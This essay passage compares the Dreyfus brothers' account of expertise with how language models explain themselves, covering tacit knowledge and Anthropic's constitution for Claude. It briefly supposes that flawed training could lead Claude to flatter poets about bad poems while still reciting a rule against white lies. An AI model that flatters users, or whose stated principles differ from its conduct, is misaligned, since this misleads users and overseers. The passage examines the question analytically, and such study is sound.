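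Language models mostly acquire skills without first being taught rules. Pre-training is a kind of imitation, because the model learns to predict what people wrote, and reinforcement learning is a kind of trial and error. The Dreyfus brothers give the example of a second-language student, who begins with rules of pronunciation, but a model is more like a native speaker, who talks for years before hearing of any rule.

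Native speakers can recite rules about their language. Many English speakers, for example, learned at school that "an" goes before a vowel, but they say "a university" and "an hour" because the choice depends on the next sound rather than the next letter. Most of them chose correctly before they could read. They never relied on the school rule, so they can't have stopped relying on it as they became fluent.

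This difference most weakens the textbook prediction, which assumes that the stated rule once guided the speaker. It also weakens the unfamiliar-case prediction, because people who learned by imitation have no taught rules to go back to when intuition fails. It doesn't undermine the omission prediction, since most of the ball-catchers whom Reed and colleagues asked couldn't describe what their eyes do.

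Dreyfus and Dreyfus later discussed untaught skills, such as holding a conversation and hammering a nail, in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). They write that when someone describes such a situation to us, what we say we would do is unreliable and can change with the wording. A novice who has learned rules, by contrast, usually does what he says he would do. If models resemble people with untaught skills, what they say they would do should change when a researcher rephrases the question. A bank could check this by describing the same loan applicant in two ways and asking its model each time what it would decide.

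A defender of the analogy can reply that models also read manuals and some of their training resembles instruction. Researchers taught networks to multiply using written steps and then removed the steps, so the networks began with explicit rules and ended with direct answers. All four predictions apply to a skill acquired this way. The comparison therefore has to be judged skill by skill, since one model may have learned long multiplication from worked steps and conversation from examples.

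### Outgrown rules and borrowed ones

The instructor pilots Hubert Dreyfus described had presumably once scanned their instruments by the rule they taught, so a pilot who recites the rule is describing a procedure he used to follow. A model that says "I carried the 1" may be repeating people's descriptions of a procedure it has never used.

Trying to follow a stated rule should affect human experts and models differently. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that an expert can recall the old rules and act on them again, but that the result will be "halting and clumsy". A model often adds long numbers more accurately when it writes out the carrying than when it answers at once, because it uses the written steps in its computation. The borrowed rule may be better than the model's own method, which counts against the prediction that following the rule interferes with performance.

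Quine's two Danish schools suggest another test. A researcher could train two small models on the same sums, but give one model explanations that describe carrying a one and the other explanations that describe adding the tens first. If both models then added in the same way but explained it differently, each would have borrowed its explanation from its training data. If the explanations changed how the models added, they would not be merely borrowed.

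In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that all such explanations are borrowed. Like Eftekharizadeh, he treats an explanation as a further run of the model, and calls the results "samples from the space of texts with the shape of justifications". He reasons that an explanation cannot reflect the process behind an answer if the model has no access to information about that process when it writes the explanation. That is true, but he doesn't show that the model lacks this access. A model writing an explanation can draw on activations it computed for earlier parts of the conversation, and training has enabled some models to report preferences that no text described to them.

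Sarkar recommends that a chatbot asked to explain itself reply that it cannot explain its own behaviour. That reply would also be a borrowed self-report, because a developer would have written it and the model would give it whether or not it was true of the answer in question.

People also borrow explanations, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, so this difference is one of degree. If the Dreyfus brothers are right, experts writing textbooks and giving interviews often state rules they no longer use. A model trained on that text would learn to repeat those rules. The textbook prediction could then hold for models because it holds for the people they imitate, even if no model had ever relied on the rules and then stopped using them.

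### Involvement, a body and responsibility

In Stuart Dreyfus's 2004 account, feelings drive progress through the later stages. Novices can blame their rules for a failure, but competent performers feel responsible for the result because they chose the plan. A competent driver who starts to skid on a bend, for example, is shaken by it. Dreyfus writes that these experiences strengthen the ways of seeing a situation that worked and inhibit those that didn't, until the performer relies on distinctions between situations instead of rules. He cites Patricia Benner's finding that student nurses who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving and eventually burned out. He also repeats the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess machines "do not give a damn" about winning, although they are good at it.

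Involvement matters most for the prediction that stating rules interferes with performance. In the Dreyfus account, an involved expert who starts thinking about rules returns to a beginner's detachment and performs worse. Unless a model has some comparable involvement to lose, the account gives no reason to expect stating rules to harm its performance. Written reasoning did make models worse at learning labels for vehicles, but the cause was a bad rule, and a better rule removed the problem.

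In Dreyfus's account, emotion makes successful behaviour more likely and unsuccessful behaviour less likely. A defender of the comparison can point out that reward does much the same in reinforcement learning. Benner's study of nurses doesn't show that emotion contributes anything beyond this, since nurses who care about their work may also practise more. Deep Blue and Deep Fritz also won at chess without caring, but they did so by searching through possible moves, which is not how Dreyfus thinks people become experts.

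A language model's lack of a body matters less to the comparison than one might expect, because a speaker without a body can also leave things out. Dreyfus's proficient driver feels in the seat of his pants that the car is going too fast, and such sensations are hard to put into words. If they were the only reason experts leave things out, a model that works entirely with text should be able to report everything. But Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 left out the estimate that its computation relied on.

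Human experts are responsible for their work, so their self-reports can also serve as commitments. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, defend the Dreyfus model against Gobet, Montero and other critics, and agree that experts' explanations can only approximate their intuition. They add that professional work rests on promises. An engineer who delivers software promises to stand behind it, repair it and make amends if it fails. Similarly, an accountant who says that she checks every invoice over $1,000 gives her employer a standard to hold her to. If she notices that she has been skipping some, she can make her statement true by starting to check them.

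A model's statement in one conversation does not normally bind it in the next. Developers can train a model to act as it says it will, but then the developers are keeping the promise. Rousse and Scapini consider it an empirical question whether future systems could competently take part in relationships that depend on such commitments, though they argue that people shouldn't hand over this responsibility completely. They describe Maya, an accountant who used ChatGPT to write code she couldn't have written herself. She checked the results against her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts, so she could answer for the work without relying on ChatGPT's explanations.

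### The Dreyfus brothers on neural networks

By 1992 hand-written rules had lost ground to neural networks, which learn from examples. Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw a resemblance to their own theory, which they wrote had "cried out for connectionist implementation", meaning implementation as a neural network. But they doubted that a network would generalise as people do.

The Dreyfus brothers warned that even tens of thousands of examples don't settle how a network will treat new ones, and that two networks could agree on all the training cases and disagree completely elsewhere. They illustrated the problem with a story they called a legend, in which the army trained a network to tell photographs of woods with tanks from photographs of woods without them. The network did well until researchers took new photographs, on which it failed completely. The original pictures with tanks came from a sunny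 day and the others from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows, a rule that fitted every training example.

Human experts have also met different cases in different orders, yet they tend to agree. The Dreyfus brothers thought this was because future experts start with similar lessons, which leave similar connections in their brains. Experience then changes those connections until no theory of the subject describes them, but the early rules still influence the result. The brothers concluded that designers should train networks in the same order, from rules and facts towards holistic responses.

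A rule that an expert has outgrown no longer guides her, but it helped shape whatever replaced it. If a chess master says she tries to control the centre, her statement may be a poor description of how she chooses moves but still a clue to how she will play. A rule that a language model has borrowed from human writing gives no such clue unless learning to state it also changed the model's behaviour.

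The Dreyfus brothers recognised a difficulty with the proposal. A player probably forms a concept such as "weakness on the king side" only after seeing many examples of it, so the conceptual stage already requires some of the experience that was supposed to follow it. Nobody knew how to build such concepts into a network either.

Developers of language models have mostly not followed this order. They begin with a huge mixture of examples and explanations and add more specific training later. The models don't generalise as arbitrarily as the brothers feared. Liu and colleagues found that different models learn tasks in a similar order, and some of the models Song and colleagues compared behaved much alike despite starting from different random weights. Shared text may lead models to generalise in similar ways, as the brothers thought shared lessons lead people to. They had listed "socialization",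 along with size and architecture, among the things a network would need to share with the human brain, and writing by millions of people may supply part of it.

Training a network on written steps and then removing them comes closer to the Dreyfus brothers' proposal, and it worked for multiplication. But the networks whose written steps were removed did worse on unusual sums, although the brothers had recommended early rules to make generalisation more reliable. Grokking also reverses the brothers' order, because the network memorises examples before it learns a general rule. Teaching rules first is therefore useful for some tasks but not required for skill.

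The Dreyfus brothers allowed that networks might become expert in isolated domains such as chess, but saw no grounds for optimism about general artificial intelligence in the next century. Martin and Williams point out in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* that Hubert Dreyfus died in 2017, before tools like ChatGPT became widely available. Looking back at his critique in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid observe that progress has exceeded even optimistic forecasts. The brothers were right to expect more from learning than from hand-written rules, but they greatly underestimated what it could achieve.

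### Whether a network contains rules at all

The Dreyfus brothers held that no description above the level of neural connections can capture what happens in an expert's brain. If the same were true of a skilled model, no rule it stated could faithfully describe its mechanism. Philosophers now debate this as a question about tacit knowledge, a term associated with Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell".

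Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, takes a position close to the Dreyfus brothers'. Cheng argues that if readable rules could completely describe a language model, they would amount to an expert system. Because expert systems are weaker than language models, no such rules can exist. He concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly those that rules can't capture. He compares training to an apprenticeship in which the master corrects without explaining, which fits models better than the lessons in the 1980 report.

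The argument generalizes too quickly from the expert systems that people managed to build to every possible set of rules. Nanda and colleagues could write their clock-arithmetic network's method as one formula, although nobody had programmed that method into it. This shows that a rule can be readable even if no expert would have thought of it, though the network is too small to show that anyone could describe a whole language model.

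Cheng also argues that skill is hard to describe because its variables all depend on one another continuously. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text, whose best wrist angle depends on the width of the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force he has just applied. But a person running to catch a ball also adjusts continuously, and a single equation accurately describes how the angle of their gaze should change, even though it may be useless for teaching someone to catch.

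Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not prevent models from explaining themselves either, contrary to Cheng's suggestion. The theorem concerns what formal systems can prove about arithmetic. Programmers have long written programs, called quines, that print their own complete source code.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge of rules as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, although Davies denied that neural networks have it. By his definition, a network has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule guides it, in Quine's sense of the word, whether or not the network can state the rule.

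Budding discusses an experiment in which researchers altered the part of a model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, so that the model placed it in Berlin. When they asked about walking to the tower, the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate. One change had affected several related answers, as it should if they had a common cause. In a later dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding sets out criteria for such tests and calls the evidence promising but preliminary. Budding also told Cursor, the Eindhoven university magazine, that this is a limited form of knowledge (*ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*).

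Budding and Cheng could both be partly right, because Budding claims only that a model can contain some particular rules, while Cheng denies that rules can describe everything it does. A self-report might then describe one of those rules correctly and leave out the rest, as experts' reports would if the omission prediction is correct. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think that discoveries inside models make it hard to maintain that they merely imitate. But a model with tacit knowledge of one rule could still state a different one, so none of this shows that its reports are accurate.

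A different objection is that some expert knowledge is never written down. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Collins and Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using what they have learned from talking in small, closed groups. Language models cannot currently take part in those conversations. If Collins and Thorne are right, a model may know a field's published rules better than its unwritten exceptions, and when it states the textbook rule, it may not be leaving out anything it knows.

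*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that a language model can find patterns in experts' decisions and turn them into concrete steps that novices can use. This challenges the idea that expertise can't be put into words, but the steps may only fit the experts' decisions, as Ebbesen and Konecni's equation fitted the bail judges' decisions, without describing how the experts made them. That may be enough for a novice if the steps work, but someone who wants to know how the experts think would need more evidence.

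### When developers write the principles

A developer can also decide what principles a model will state. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document about the values and conduct it intends the model to have. The earlier constitution listed standalone principles. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company now also gives reasons, because it wants Claude to apply broad principles in new situations rather than follow specific rules mechanically.

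In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally favour "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". They compare this to trusting "experienced senior professionals to exercise judgment based on experience rather than following rigid checklists". They care more about Claude's ethical practice than its ethical theories, and hope it will weigh considerations quickly and sensibly as it works. They keep firm rules for a few dangers where a mistake would be so serious that predictable behaviour matters more than case-by-case judgment.

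Askell and colleagues also worry about what a narrow rule might teach a model. A model trained always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. This resembles the Dreyfus brothers' claim that early rules have a lasting effect on later skill, but here the effect is unwelcome. Askell and colleagues present this concern as their current understanding and describe no experiment that tests it.

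The senior professional resembles a Dreyfus expert only in part. Askell and colleagues want Claude to understand its situation so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself", which Dreyfus's experts cannot do. They also expect judgement to cope with unfamiliar cases where rules fail, whereas the Dreyfus brothers expected experts to go back to rules in such cases. Askell and colleagues want Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. If the Dreyfus brothers are right about skilled judgement, that would be hard for a model that acquired it the way humans do.

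Anthropic uses the constitution throughout training. Claude generates training data from it, including material that helps a model learn the document, example conversations, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. This data teaches a model both what the constitution says and how to act, and a model might learn the text well but the conduct badly. If Claude recites a principle correctly, that shows that training conveyed the text and is some evidence that Anthropic also trained the matching conduct, but it cannot show that Claude learned to act that way.

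If a faulty batch of example conversations rewarded Claude for praising bad poems, Claude might flatter poets while still reciting the constitution's rule against white lies. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that training can make models' reports follow such changes in their behaviour, but they trained their models on explanations of observed behaviour, whereas the constitution describes intended behaviour. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and may be unsure whether its introspective reports are accurate.

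Claude's agreeing with its values isn't much better evidence that they guide its behaviour than its reciting them. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will come to endorse these values, because they think merely imposed values are brittle and may not match behaviour. That may well be true of people, but Claude learns from a document that explains why its values are good, so it could learn to express agreement whether or not the values guide what it does.

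The same text helps to produce both the principle Claude states and the behaviour that principle is supposed to describe. A match between them is therefore less surprising than it would be in a human expert, and a developer can infer from a mismatch that some part of the training has failed. People also recite other people's principles. The San Diego judges set bail by something like the Vera rules in a survey and decided differently in court, but nobody had used those rules to write and grade thousands of practice decisions for them.

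A model's account of its own procedure is also harder to check when the model relies on judgement instead of rules. Yuval Shany, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that many parts of the constitution state broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, although it also ranks priorities and gives examples. If Claude says "I never tell white lies", a tester can check this by asking for its opinion of a hundred bad poems. Another example in the constitution is a user whose pet has died of a preventable illness. Claude should not necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight makes things clearer. If Claude explained such a reply by saying "I balanced honesty with compassion", the explanation would fit almost any reply it might have given.

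A tester can get a more useful answer by asking Claude what it would have done in a different situation. She could ask whether it would have named the missed symptoms if the owner had been a vet who wanted to avoid the same mistake, and then run the conversation with that change. This would test Claude's prediction, which is more useful than a claim to have balanced two values because that claim can't be tested.
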